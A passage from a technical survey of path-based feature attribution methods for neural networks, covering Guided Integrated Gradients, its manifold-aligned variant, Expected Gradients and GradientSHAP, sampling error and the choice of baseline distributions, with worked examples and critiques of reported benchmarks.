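$$\ell_{\text{noise}} + \lambda \int_0^1 \big\|\gamma(\alpha) - \gamma^{\mathrm{IG}}(\alpha)\big\|\, d\alpha,$$

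where $\gamma^{\mathrm{IG}}$ is the straight line. With $\lambda = 0$ the penalty vanishes, and a very large $\lambda$ gives back IG.

In practice, the method approximates the penalty with anchors, which are points on the straight line that the path must pass through. $K$ anchors split the line into $K + 1$ equal segments. The algorithm runs Guided IG on each segment and adds up the attributions.

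One anchor at the midpoint $(1, 0.5)$ already changes the $(2,1)$ example a good deal. On the way to the anchor, $x_1$ moves first and gets 0, and $x_2$ gets 0.5. On the way from the anchor to the input, $x_1$ again moves first, but $x_2$ is now 0.5, so $x_1$ gets 0.5 and $x_2$ gets 1. The total is $(0.5, 1.5)$. In general, $K$ anchors give

$$\Big(1 - \tfrac{1}{K+1},\; 1 + \tfrac{1}{K+1}\Big),$$

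which is about $(0.95, 1.05)$ for 20 anchors and approaches the IG result as $K$ grows.

However, if the straight line runs through a region of large stray gradients, an anchor there forces the path back into that region. Kapishnikov and colleagues suggest 20 anchors as a reasonable default, mainly because that setting did consistently well across their tests.

### The closed-path test

Since nobody knows the correct attributions for a real network, the researchers looked for a case where the answer seems clear. Suppose a path starts at an image $A$, goes to two random points $B$ and $C$, and returns to $A$. The input has not changed, so every feature ought to receive zero attribution. They support this by defining the true attribution as the average over all possible paths. Every closed path then has a reverse whose attributions cancel its own, so the average is zero.

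They drew 50 such loops for each of 200 ImageNet photographs, 10,000 loops in all. On each loop they applied IG or Guided IG to the three legs and added the results.

| Mean squared error (× 10⁻⁷) | MobileNet | Inception | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 3.82 | 5.94 | 6.71 |
| Guided IG | 0.73 | 1.44 | 1.86 |
| Ratio | 5.2 | 4.1 | 3.6 |

A lower error on this test is weak evidence of accuracy, because a method that returned zero for every pixel would score perfectly. Requiring completeness would not help, because splitting the output change equally among all pixels satisfies completeness and also cancels exactly around every loop. This equal split is the uninformative limit of Myana and colleagues' method.

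The squared error also depends on the size of the attributions. Halving every attribution would cut the error by a factor of four, so shrinking the values to roughly half would alone produce a reduction of 3.6 to 5.2 times.

Guided IG also does worse on some simple loops. One such loop in the running example goes from $(0,0)$ to $(2,1)$ and straight back. IG gives $(1,1)$ on the way out and $(-1,-1)$ on the way back, which cancel. Guided IG gives $(0,2)$ on the way out. On the way back, $x_1$ has the smaller slope, so it moves alone from 2 to 1. The slopes are then equal, and both features fall together to 0. The return leg gives $(-1.5, -0.5)$, so the loop adds up to $(-1.5, 1.5)$ instead of zero.

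The test measures how much the attributions depend on the path between two inputs. Guided IG's results on random loops suggest that its attributions depend less on the path than IG's do, or are smaller, or both.

### Tests against annotations and against the model

The remaining experiments used ROC-AUC against human annotation and the Softmax Information Curve. The ImageNet tests covered about 4,000 photographs per network, and a second set came from 5,000 photographs in Open Images. Both sets included only annotated photographs whose class was among the network's top five predictions. The third set was 165 retina images, used with a network that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease.

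The table includes two methods for comparison. The edge detector marks pixels that differ from their neighbours and does not use the network. Grad-CAM builds its map from gradients at the network's last convolutional layer and does not integrate along a path.

| Test | Edge detector | IG | Guided IG, no anchors | Guided IG, 20 anchors | Guided IG, 40 anchors | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
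| ROC-AUC, ImageNet (Inception) | 0.610 | 0.655 | 0.712 | 0.696 | 0.690 | 0.761 |
| ROC-AUC, Open Images | 0.606 | 0.557 | 0.630 | 0.624 | 0.615 | 0.474 |
| ROC-AUC, retina images | 0.643 | 0.833 | 0.619 | 0.863 | 0.865 | 0.837 |
| Information curve, ImageNet (Inception) | 0.371 | 0.499 | 0.516 | 0.546 | 0.551 | 0.739 |
| Information curve, Open Images | 0.537 | 0.694 | 0.634 | 0.701 | 0.734 | 0.662 |

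On ImageNet, Guided IG without anchors scores clearly higher than IG on ROC-AUC, by 0.057 for Inception. But the edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, scores 0.610, only 0.045 below IG, and on Open Images it scores higher than IG. Much of a method's ROC-AUC score on photographs can therefore come from the image alone.

Guided IG failed most clearly on the retina images. Without anchors it scored 0.619, below both IG (0.833) and the edge detector. With 20 anchors it scored 0.863. Since there were only 165 images, the gain of 0.03 over IG may be chance, but the loss of 0.21 without anchors is hard to explain that way. The number of anchors has a large effect here, and someone who relied on the ImageNet results would have chosen the wrong number.

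The best number of anchors also depends on the measure. On both sets of photographs, ROC-AUC is highest with no anchors, while the information curve is highest with 40. This may be because unanchored paths concentrate more credit on the annotated object than the network's response warrants. The experiments can't confirm this, but we would expect it from the $(2,1)$ example.

Part of Guided IG's advantage also depends on the black baseline. When the researchers averaged over two random baselines instead, unanchored Guided IG's lead over IG shrank from 0.057 to 0.033 on ImageNet and from 0.073 to 0.007 on Open Images. On the retina images, the lead of the version with 20 anchors shrank from 0.030 to 0.001.

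IG with SmoothGrad is another strong competitor. It reached an ROC-AUC of 0.773 on ImageNet with Inception, well above Guided IG alone. Adding SmoothGrad to unanchored Guided IG gave almost the same score, 0.776, and Kapishnikov and colleagues conclude that the two techniques probably remove the same noise. With 20 anchors, the combination reached 0.795. On the retina images, however, smoothing lowered IG's score from 0.833 to 0.637.

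Guided IG improves on IG for photographs, but in the Guided IG paper's own comparison, Grad-CAM beat every version of plain Guided IG on both ImageNet measures. The gap is wide on the information curve (0.739 against 0.551).

### Unrealistic inputs along the path

IG moves all pixels at the same rate, while Guided IG moves the pixels with the smallest gradients first. In the original paper's example, a photograph of a flower pot, the background can therefore appear while the pot is still partly missing. The network never saw such images in training, so its gradients there may reflect how it happens to extrapolate.

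Akhtar and Jalwana (2023), in *Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution*, raise a version of this objection against path methods in general. The theory assumes that every value on the path lies between a feature's absence and its full presence, but nobody has shown that existing paths satisfy this for images. They credit Kapishnikov's group with coming closest to the problem, but point out that Guided IG alters the path without checking the features on it.

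Their own method keeps the straight-line path and filters the gradients along it. It counts a pixel's gradient at a point on the path only if that gradient has the same sign as the pixel's gradient at the input and a smaller magnitude. They also build a new baseline, which must give nearly the same logits as the input but differ from it by at least a set amount at every pixel. On 2,500 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50, the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve rose from 0.371 for IG to 0.531.

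Almost all of that gain came from the baseline. When Akhtar and Jalwana applied the filter with IG's usual baseline, the score was only 0.381, and for VGG-16 it rose from 0.253 to 0.255. If invalid features on the path were a major source of error, removing them should have helped more. However, the filter uses only one definition of validity, and they did not test it on Guided IG paths.

Realistic inputs lie in a small part of input space called the data manifold. In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient Based Explanations*, Bordt and colleagues (2023) found that attributions look more sensible to people when they point in directions in which realistic images vary. In the extended version (2022), IG came closer to these directions than the plain gradient on all six datasets. These results support paying attention to the manifold, but they concern the finished attributions and do not establish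 that the path must stay among realistic images.

### Manifold-Aligned Guided IG

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution*, make the objection to Guided IG precise and propose a replacement. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs vary together, along edges and textures. A step that changes only a selected set of pixels nearly always has a part, $\Delta_\perp$, that points away from the manifold. They prove that a small step $\Delta$ from a point on the manifold leaves it whenever

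$$\|\Delta_\perp\| > \frac{\|\Delta\|^2}{\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is larger for a manifold that bends more gently. For small enough steps, the right side shrinks faster than the left, so the condition usually holds.

The proof does not establish that Guided IG strays further from the manifold than IG does. It assumes that the step begins at a realistic image, while the usual path begins at a black one, and a step along IG's straight line will generally leave the manifold too. Anchors would keep Guided IG's path closer to the straight line, but Kim and colleagues object that they bring back the noisy line that Guided IG was supposed to avoid.

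They solve this by choosing the path in the latent space of a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained on images. The encoder $E$ compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers, called latent values, and the decoder $D$ turns the list back into an image. Changing one latent value changes many pixels in a coordinated way, so the decoded image is more likely to look realistic.

The algorithm encodes the baseline and the input and then moves from one list $z$ to the other. At each step it decodes the current list and computes how sensitive the classifier's output is to each latent value:

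$$\nabla_z f\big(D(z)\big) = J_D(z)^{\top}\, \nabla_x f\big(D(z)\big),$$

where $J_D$ is the matrix of the decoder's partial derivatives. It selects the 5% of latent values with the smallest absolute gradients and moves them part of the way towards their values for the input. This is Guided IG's greedy rule applied to latent values instead of pixels.

The algorithm still assigns attributions to pixels. It multiplies each pixel's gradient by that pixel's change between successive decoded images and adds up the results along the path. Because no autoencoder reproduces images perfectly, the algorithm replaces the first and last decoded images with the true baseline and input. This preserves completeness, up to numerical error. With 200 steps, the gap between the sum of attributions and the change in output was 10% to 33% smaller than for Guided IG, depending on the dataset.

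*Manifold Integrated Gradients* (2024) had already placed the path in a latent space, where it follows the shortest curves on a learned manifold. These curves do not depend on the classifier, so they can still cross regions where its gradients are noisy.

The largest comparison by Kim and colleagues used 5,000 ImageNet photographs and the ResNet18 network. The last column of results comes from a check that randomises the network's parameters. A higher score means the map changes more consistently in response, and so depends more on what the network has learned.

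| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion minus deletion | Randomisation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.259 | 0.105 | 0.154 | 0.073 |
| Guided IG | 0.321 | 0.068 | 0.253 | 0.308 |
| Manifold-Aligned Guided IG | 0.343 | 0.076 | 0.267 | 0.625 |

The new method improves the combined score by only 0.014 over Guided IG, whereas Guided IG improves on IG by 0.099. The new method's deletion score is also slightly worse than Guided IG's. Guided IG's randomisation score counts in its favour too, because its map responds more to the network's parameters than a map produced purely by the mechanics of the path should.

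Gains were larger in smaller tests on photographs of pets and flowers. For ResNet18 on pets, the combined score was 0.379 for IG, 0.363 for Guided IG and 0.464 for the new method. The new method beat Guided IG in all nine combinations of three datasets and three networks. Kim and colleagues list no anchors in their settings for Guided IG, so they probably compared their method with the version to which their objection applies most.

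They also checked whether the new paths are more realistic. One measure was LPIPS, which estimates how different two images look by comparing their features inside a neural network. The average LPIPS distance between the images on the path and the input fell by about 28% on all three datasets. They acknowledge that this measure is indirect, because a path that approaches the input sooner scores better whether or not its images are realistic.

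A more direct check compared the images on the path with real images in the classifier's feature space. The share of path images that fell within the range of real ones rose from 40% to 57% with the new paths. The distance to the average real image, adjusted for how real images vary, was almost identical for the two methods (29.9 and 29.8). The new paths seem somewhat more realistic, but 43% of their images still fall outside the range of real ones. None of these checks included IG's straight line, so they don't show whether Guided IG's paths are less realistic than IG's.

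The choice of autoencoder also matters. On 500 ImageNet photographs with ResNet18, the combined score was 0.271 with an autoencoder trained on ImageNet and 0.236 with one from the image generator Kandinsky 2.1. Guided IG, which uses no autoencoder, scored 0.254. The Kandinsky autoencoder reproduced the photographs most accurately of the four tested, so accurate reconstruction does not guarantee good attributions. Users have to find an autoencoder that suits their images, and its errors can affect the explanation even though the classifier does not use it.

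Computing time also increases, from about 1.0 second per image for IG on the pet photographs to 2.2 seconds for Guided IG and 5.1 seconds for the manifold-aligned version. Kim and colleagues report that their method still scores below Grad-CAM on ImageNet insertion, as Guided IG did on both ImageNet measures in 2021.

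## Expected Gradients: averaging over baselines drawn from data

Guided IG changes the path but keeps one weakness of IG. It gives zero attribution to any feature that has the same value in the input and the baseline, however much the model depends on that feature. With the usual black baseline, every black pixel gets zero attribution. A network may recognise a panda partly by its black ears, but the attribution map will leave them blank. With a white baseline, the ears can receive attribution, but the white face gets none.

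With a single black baseline, black pixels receive no credit because their values don't change along the path. Erion and colleagues designed Expected Gradients to fix this by averaging over many baselines drawn from the training data. A pixel that is black in the input has a different colour in most training photographs, so its value changes along most of the paths and it can receive credit.

### From many integrals to one average

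Write $\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x')$ for the IG attribution of feature $i$ with baseline $x'$, and $D$ for the reference distribution. Expected Gradients is the average

$$\mathrm{ExpectedGradients}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\big[\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x')\big].$$

Computed literally, this is very expensive. With 50,000 training images as baselines and 50 steps for each, a single map would need 2.5 million gradients. But the integral inside IG is itself an average, taken over positions $\alpha$ spread evenly along the line. The two averages can therefore merge into one:

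$$\mathrm{ExpectedGradients}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\; \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right],$$

where $U(0,1)$ is the uniform distribution between 0 and 1.

Expected Gradients estimates this average by sampling. The algorithm draws a random baseline and a random position on the line, computes the gradient at that point, and multiplies each partial derivative by the difference $x_i - x'_i$. It repeats this $n$ times and averages the results. Each draw requires computing only one gradient, so the user sets $n$ instead of choosing separate numbers of baselines and steps. The draws are independent, so they can run in parallel, unlike the steps of Guided IG.

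### What the attributions add up to

Averaging IG's completeness equation over the baselines gives

$$\sum_i \mathrm{ExpectedGradients}_i(x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\big[f(x')\big].$$

The attributions thus explain why the output for this input differs from the average output over the baselines. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) deals with forecasts for bank stress tests and loan-loss accounting, where an analyst may instead want to know why the forecast changed between two runs. The right baseline is then the input to the first run. With that as the only baseline, Expected Gradients becomes a randomised way of computing IG.

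For the running example, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$ with input $(1,1)$, take the four corners of the unit square as equally likely baselines:

| Baseline | Output at baseline | IG for $x_1$ | IG for $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

Expected Gradients returns $(0.375, 0.375)$. These attributions sum to 0.75, the difference between the model's output at the input (1) and its average output over the baselines (0.25). The last baseline is the input itself, so it contributes zero to both features, which lowers both averages.

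The blind spot appears when the input changes to $(0,1)$, where the output is 0. IG from the baseline $(0,0)$ gives both features zero, while Expected Gradients with the four corners as baselines gives $(-0.375, 0.125)$. Feature 1 corresponds to the black pixel, and its attribution is negative because its value of 0 keeps the output below average.

Running IG once from the average baseline takes less computation than Expected Gradients, but can give different attributions. For the four corners, the average baseline is $(0.5, 0.5)$, and IG from there to the input $(1,1)$ gives $(0.375, 0.375)$, the same as Expected Gradients. If only $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ can occur, with equal probability, the average baseline and its IG attributions stay the same, but Expected Gradients gives $(0.25, 0.25)$. The results differ because the average output over the baselines has risen to 0.5, and the average baseline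 doesn't capture how the two features vary together.

### Sampling error

Each draw in the four-corner example gives $x_1$ a value of $\alpha$ if the baseline is $(0,0)$, 1 if it is $(0,1)$, and 0 otherwise. The mean is 0.375 and the mean square is $(\tfrac{1}{3} + 1)/4 = \tfrac{1}{3}$, so the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3} - 0.375^2} \approx 0.44,$$

which is larger than the attribution itself. The standard error of an average over $n$ draws is $0.44/\sqrt{n}$. With 100 draws it is 0.044, or 12% of the attribution, and halving it takes four times as many draws.

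Two runs can therefore rank the features differently. Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ should receive equal attributions, but the difference between their estimates has a standard deviation of 0.07 after 100 draws, so one run may put $x_1$ clearly ahead and the next may put $x_2$ ahead.

Most of this error comes from the choice of baseline, which accounts for 0.172 of the total variance of 0.193 per draw. The position on the line accounts for only 0.021. With 100 gradient evaluations, it is therefore better to draw 100 baselines with one position each than ten baselines with ten random positions each, which would give a standard error of 0.13, three times as high.

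The completeness check is less useful here than it is for IG because it can't detect an unrepresentative set of baselines. Software can compare the sum of the attributions with the output at the input minus the average output over the baselines it drew, which can reveal errors from the positions on the line. But if it drew only $(0,1)$, the attributions are $(1, 0)$ and the output rises from 0 to 1, so the gap is zero even though the attribution of $x_1$ should be 0.375. A better test is to repeat the calculation with new draws and see how much the individual attributions change.

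Random sampling also converges more slowly than a Riemann sum. For smooth models, its error shrinks in proportion to $m^{-1/2}$, where $m$ is the number of samples, while the error of a Riemann sum shrinks in proportion to $m^{-1}$, according to Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026) in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*. Their variant can use a Riemann sum because, unlike baselines drawn from training data, its baselines all lie on one line between a starting point and the input.

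With a small, fixed set of baselines, a user can avoid random sampling by running IG from each baseline and averaging the results. For the four corners, 20 steps per baseline take 80 gradients and give 0.381 for each feature, an error of 0.006. The standard error of 80 random draws is 0.049. Running IG from every baseline is impractical when the baselines are tens of thousands of training images.

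Erion and colleagues checked convergence on a synthetic dataset of 1,000 samples. They computed attributions using all 1,000 samples as baselines, then measured how much attributions from fewer draws differed from these. The difference had mostly levelled off by 100 to 200 draws, and they used 200 in their benchmark. The dataset had 60 features and a linear target, so 200 draws may not be enough for a deep network applied to a photograph.

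### GradientSHAP

Many people use Expected Gradients under the name GradientSHAP. Sarpong and Commey give the two the same formula, and the *Expected Gradients* page in the documentation for the R package innsight uses "GradSHAP" as another name for the method. GradientExplainer, in the Python library SHAP, computes Expected Gradients. The version in Captum, a library for explaining PyTorch models, can also add Gaussian noise to the input before each draw, which combines the method with SmoothGrad. The noise is zero by default.

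SHAP and Captum differ much more in their default number of draws, 200 and 5 respectively, than in their formulas. In the four-corner example, these defaults give standard errors of 0.03 and 0.20, and the second is more than half of the attribution. A map made with Captum's default will probably contain a good deal of sampling noise. SHAP lets users fix the random seed, which makes a run repeatable but no more accurate, and can return variances that indicate how large the noise is.

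SHAP values are named after Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The calculation for one baseline is the same as the earlier one for $\min(x_1, x_2)$, which switches the features to their input values one at a time and averages each feature's effect on the output over all possible orders. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) proves that averaging these single-baseline values over a distribution of baselines gives the SHAP values for that distribution.

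GradientSHAP averages over the same baselines as SHAP but uses IG for each one, so the two agree whenever IG equals the Shapley value. IG does so for the running product with any baseline, so $(0.375, 0.375)$ is also the exact SHAP result for the four corners. IG and the Shapley value differ for $\min(x_1, x_2)$, where IG gave $(1, 0)$ and the average over orders gave $(0.5, 0.5)$. More draws would bring GradientSHAP closer to $(1, 0)$ but no closer to the Shapley values. According to Captum's documentation, the approximation assumes that the features are independent and that their effects add up.

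### The original benchmark

Erion and colleagues compared Expected Gradients with IG, the plain gradient and random attributions on synthetic data with 60 features, some in groups of three with a correlation of 0.99. The target was a linear function of the features. They trained a model on 900 samples and tested the attributions on 100.

They used 18 metrics, which are variations on insertion and deletion. Each metric keeps or removes the top-ranked features. The ranking goes by the most positive attributions, the most negative ones or the largest in absolute size. A masked feature receives its mean value, a resampled value or an imputed one. These choices combine to $2 \times 3 \times 3 = 18$ scores, and higher is better on all of them. Four of the 18 are:

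| Metric | Expected Gradients | IG | Plain gradient | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep positive, mean value | 3.731 | 3.667 | 0.096 | 0.033 |
| Remove positive, imputed value | 3.525 | 3.365 | −0.020 | −0.106 |
| Keep absolute, imputed value | 0.919 | 0.920 | 0.887 | 0.715 |
| Remove absolute, imputed value | 0.880 | 0.822 | 0.616 | 0.275 |

Expected Gradients scored higher than IG on 17 of the 18 metrics. The lead was between 1% and 5% on 14 of them, below 0.5% on two and 7% on one. Both methods scored far higher than the plain gradient on the metrics that use the sign of the attributions.

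The paper reports that Expected Gradients was significantly better than the next best method, with $p = 7.2 \times 10^{-5}$. This is the probability of getting at least 17 heads in 18 tosses of a fair coin:

$$\frac{18 + 1}{2^{18}} \approx 7.2 \times 10^{-5}.$$

The calculation treats the metrics as 18 independent coin tosses, but they all score the same attributions, and some are nearly duplicates. For example, with mean values, Expected Gradients scored 3.731 for keeping the positive features and 3.759 for removing the negative ones. With resampled values, it scored 3.800 and 3.830. If only six of the comparisons were independent, the probability of winning all six by chance would be 1/64, or about 0.016. With three, it would be 1/8. The test also doesn't show whether the lead would hold on a new dataset or with a retrained model, because it counts metrics, not repetitions of the experiment.

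On a second synthetic dataset, with uncorrelated features, Expected Gradients won or tied on all 18 metrics. The target was again linear, so the two datasets are a limited test. A linear model has a constant slope $w_i$ for each feature, so Expected Gradients reduces to $w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x'_i])$, which is what IG gives from the average baseline. On such data, any difference between the methods must come largely from IG's choice of baseline. The benchmark is decent evidence that Expected Gradients is no worse than IG on simple tabular data, but it has little bearing on image networks.

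### Use during training

Erion and colleagues wanted a method cheap enough to use while a network is still learning. They add a penalty on the attributions, called an attribution prior, to the usual training loss:

$$\text{loss} + \lambda\, \Omega(\Phi).$$

Here $\Phi$ contains the attributions for the training examples, $\Omega$ is the penalty and $\lambda$ is its strength. For images, $\Omega$ adds up the absolute differences between the attributions of neighbouring pixels, so a speckled map gets a larger penalty than a smooth one. The researchers rescale each map before computing the penalty so that the network can't reduce it by shrinking all its attributions towards zero.

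Training with IG would need 20 to 300 extra gradients per example at every step, whereas one draw per example was enough for Expected Gradients in the image experiments. Erion and colleagues compare this with ordinary mini-batch training, where each step uses a rough estimate of the gradient of the loss and the errors average out over many steps. Other images from the same batch serve as baselines, which avoids loading more data. One pass through the training set uses tens of thousands of baselines.

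Sampling errors average out in the attributions but not in the absolute differences between them, so the comparison with mini-batches is not exact. In the four-corner example, the two exact attributions are equal, so the penalty on their difference should be 0. A single draw with baseline $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$ gives a difference of 1, and the other two baselines give 0, so the average penalty is 0.5. Training with one draw therefore penalises sampling noise as well as real roughness. It can still produce smoother maps, but it minimises a somewhat different objective from the one in the formula.

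The main image test used a VGG16 network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. The smoothness penalty lowered test accuracy from 0.93 to 0.85 but made the network more robust to noise. At high noise levels, it was more than twice as accurate as the network trained without the penalty. The researchers chose the penalty strength that made the attributions smoothest while keeping accuracy within 10% of the original. With a limit of 1%, accuracy fell only to 0.925, but the gain in robustness was small. Penalising plain gradients also gave a small gain.

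Results on other images were mixed. On handwritten digits, penalising the plain gradient worked about as well as penalising Expected Gradients. On ImageNet, one pass of fine-tuning with the penalty cut VGG16's accuracy from 0.709 to 0.699, and another quarter of a pass with a stronger penalty cut it to 0.674. The smoother maps also describe a different network from the original, so they don't help anyone who needs to explain a model already in use.

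The penalties worked better on data other than images. One that favours a few important features made mortality predictions more accurate when the network was trained on records from only 100 patients. Another, which encourages similar attributions for related genes, improved predictions of how leukaemia cells respond to drugs. The mortality experiment used 100 draws and the leukaemia experiment used 10, so the evidence for using a single draw comes from the image tests.

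### How many draws training needs

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, questioned whether one draw is enough. They first scored one-draw maps as explanations of the AlexNet network on ImageNet. On the metric that keeps the positive features, one draw of Expected Gradients scored 4.92, against 7.57 for IG with 128 steps and 3.68 for random attributions. On the metric that removes the largest attributions, where lower is better, it scored 13.76, against 14.10 for random attributions. A single draw makes a poor map, consistent with the standard deviation of 0.44 in the running example, but it may still be good enough for one training step among thousands.

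They then repeated the mortality experiment with different numbers of draws. Predictions improved with more draws, so more accurate attributions did make the penalty more effective. Expected Gradients needed about 32 draws to match their own method, which uses one gradient, and did slightly better with more.

Their method works on networks without bias terms, the constants that each layer normally adds to its output. If such a network uses ReLUs, doubling the input doubles the output. The gradient is then the same all along the line from the zero baseline to the input, and IG becomes

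$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = x_i\, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

One gradient gives the exact integral. Removing the bias terms lowered top-five accuracy on ImageNet only slightly, from 92.6% to 91.1% for ResNet-50 and from 90.4% to 90.3% for VGG16.

Hesse and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with each method. A training step took 1.12 seconds with Expected Gradients using 32 draws, about 130 times as long as the 0.0086 seconds with their method. Expected Gradients used 14.6 GB of memory and their method used 4.2 GB.

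The factor of 130 applies only to this setting. The batch contained just two images, and the figure of 32 draws came from a small network with 118 medical features. Nobody had shown that a ResNet-50 needs as many. Erion and colleagues used one draw for images, which would have required far less computation. They had also disputed an earlier report that Expected Gradients was too slow to train on photographs of skin lesions. When they reran that comparison on the full VGG16 network, Expected Gradients was faster than the competing method and used less memory. They suggest that the earlier test may have used too many draws.

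The one-gradient method also reintroduces the problem that Expected Gradients was designed to solve. The one-gradient baseline is always zero, so a pixel with a value of zero gets no credit. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that this can be misleading and that other baselines may suit some tasks better.

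## Which reference distribution to sample from

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* points out that Expected Gradients replaces the choice of a single baseline with the choice of a distribution of baselines. Erion and colleagues use the training data. Noise, blurred images or a selected group of training examples would also satisfy the formula, and each can give different attributions. According to *IG2* (2024), there is no consensus on which baseline is best.

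The choice depends on what the user wants to know. The attributions explain the gap between the output at the input and the average output over the baselines. A rejected loan applicant might ask why she scored lower than the average applicant, or lower than the average accepted applicant, and a feature can matter for one question but not the other.

For the running example, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$ with input $(1,1)$, four reference distributions give four different results:

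| Equally likely baselines | Average output | Attributions | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) only | 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | Why 1 and not the output with both features at zero? |
| The four corners | 0.25 | (0.375, 0.375) | Why more than the average case? |
| (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 0.5 | (0, 0.5) | Why more than other cases with $x_1 = 1$? |
| (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) | 1 | (0, 0) | Why the same as these two cases? |

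In the third row, $x_1$ gets no credit because it has the same value in every baseline as in the input. In the fourth, the baselines have the same output as the input, so there is no difference in output to attribute. The attributions from the separate baselines are $(-0.75, 0.75)$ and $(0.75, -0.75)$, which average to zero.

### Constant, blurred and random baselines

A constant baseline is the simplest choice, but the model may treat its value as informative. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the example of a health record that includes blood sugar. A level of 0 would be fatal, so 0 is a poor stand-in for missing information. If a patient did have that level, IG with a baseline of zeros would attribute none of the model's warning to blood sugar.

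For images, the article compares several alternatives to a constant colour:

- **Maximum distance:** each pixel takes the valid value furthest from its own. Every pixel then changes along the path, but the baseline still contains a lot of information about the original image.
- **Blur:** a blurred copy of the input loses its detail. This favours pixels that differ from their neighbours, because blurring barely changes smooth areas.
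- **Uniform noise:** each pixel takes a random value from the valid range.
- **Gaussian noise:** the baseline is the input plus random noise.

A single random baseline image can match the input at some pixels by chance, and those pixels then get no attribution, so the article suggests averaging over many random baselines.

With Gaussian noise, however, averaging also removes much of the explanation. In a linear model, Expected Gradients gives the same result as IG from the average baseline. If the noise is centred on the input, that average is the input itself, so every feature gets zero. The running product example also gives $(0, 0)$. In a curved model, the remaining attributions depend on how the slopes change around the input, not on how the features produced the output. Limiting the noise to valid pixel values, as the article does, shifts the average for very dark and very bright pixels.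 With enough noise, the distribution approaches uniform noise, so the noise level strongly affects what the attributions mean.

The article tested these baselines on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs with the Inception V4 network, using 500 samples for each map. One test replaced the top-ranked pixels with the mean value or with a blurred version and measured the fall in the logit. Training images and uniform noise did better than most other baselines. The blurred baseline did as well as those two when the test also used blurring, which suggests that a baseline can score higher when it resembles the test's method of removing pixels. A second test removed a box around the map's centre of mass. All the baselines scored about the same on this test, only slightly better than random maps, possibly because most objects are near the middle of the photograph. The article does not name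 a best baseline.

An experiment on altered handwritten digits shows why a sensible-looking map is weak evidence for a baseline. The brightness of a patch in the top left corner of each image encoded the correct label, and a network trained on these images relied heavily on the patch. Expected Gradients with training images as baselines highlighted the patch. An edge detector highlighted the digit, which looks more reasonable but is wrong for this network. The patch is black in images of the digit 0, so IG with a black baseline would give it zero attribution in those images.

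### Tabular data

Uniform noise worked well as a baseline for photographs but badly for tabular data. In *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) compared six types of baseline on five datasets covering physical activity, credit card fraud, crime rates, spam and reoffending. They used IG, DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP on a neural network with one hidden layer, and KernelSHAP on a support vector machine. For each combination, they replaced the highest-ranked features with random noise and measured how far the model's F1 score fell. F1 combines precision and recall, and remains informative when one class is rare.

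No baseline performed best in every case. Constant values, blurring, Gaussian noise and samples of training data were often competitive, while uniform noise and the maximum distance baseline often did little or no better than random choices. Haug and colleagues suggest that the last two produce rows unlike any in the data. Uniform sampling makes extreme values as likely as typical ones, and the maximum distance baseline may be an outlier.

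The good result for constant baselines may be partly due to the researchers rescaling the continuous features to have a mean of zero. If the constant was zero, it was the average value of each of these features, and so a reasonable summary of the training data. In a table with raw values, zero could be as misleading as it was for blood sugar. The good result for Gaussian noise is also hard to interpret, because averaging over the whole noise distribution would give every feature of a linear model an attribution of zero. With few draws, each attribution is roughly the feature's slope times a random number, so features with steep slopes still tend to rank high.

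*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) reports a more pessimistic result. It tested whether attributions help with practical tasks, such as identifying features that a model uses spuriously. In almost all the experiments, on both tabular and image data, IG and SHAP did little better than random guessing. With IG, a baseline of zeros was generally worse than one made of each feature's minimum value, but often neither helped much. The paper concludes that nobody can know the right baseline in advance without strong additional knowledge of the data and the model.

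### References similar to the input

Many baselines sampled from the training data have little to do with the input. For a photograph of a dog, they may be ships, mushrooms and street signs. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues argue in *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) that Expected Gradients therefore gives too much credit to the background. They propose sampling only from training images for which the model gives similar outputs.

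The method records the logits for all training images and groups images with similar logits into clusters. It finds the cluster that matches the input, divides it into smaller groups and picks a representative image from each. It then samples baselines from these representatives in proportion to the size of their groups. The rest works like Expected Gradients, with one random point on the line between each baseline and the input.

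Yang and colleagues motivate this with a function that equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both features are at most 1 and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1. With a baseline of $(0,0)$, IG gives $(2.5, 3.5)$ for the input $(1.5, 1.5)$ and $(10, 6)$ for $(4, 4)$. They call this misleading because $x_1$ has three times the weight of $x_2$ at both inputs. A nearby baseline gives attributions in a 3:1 ratio for both inputs.

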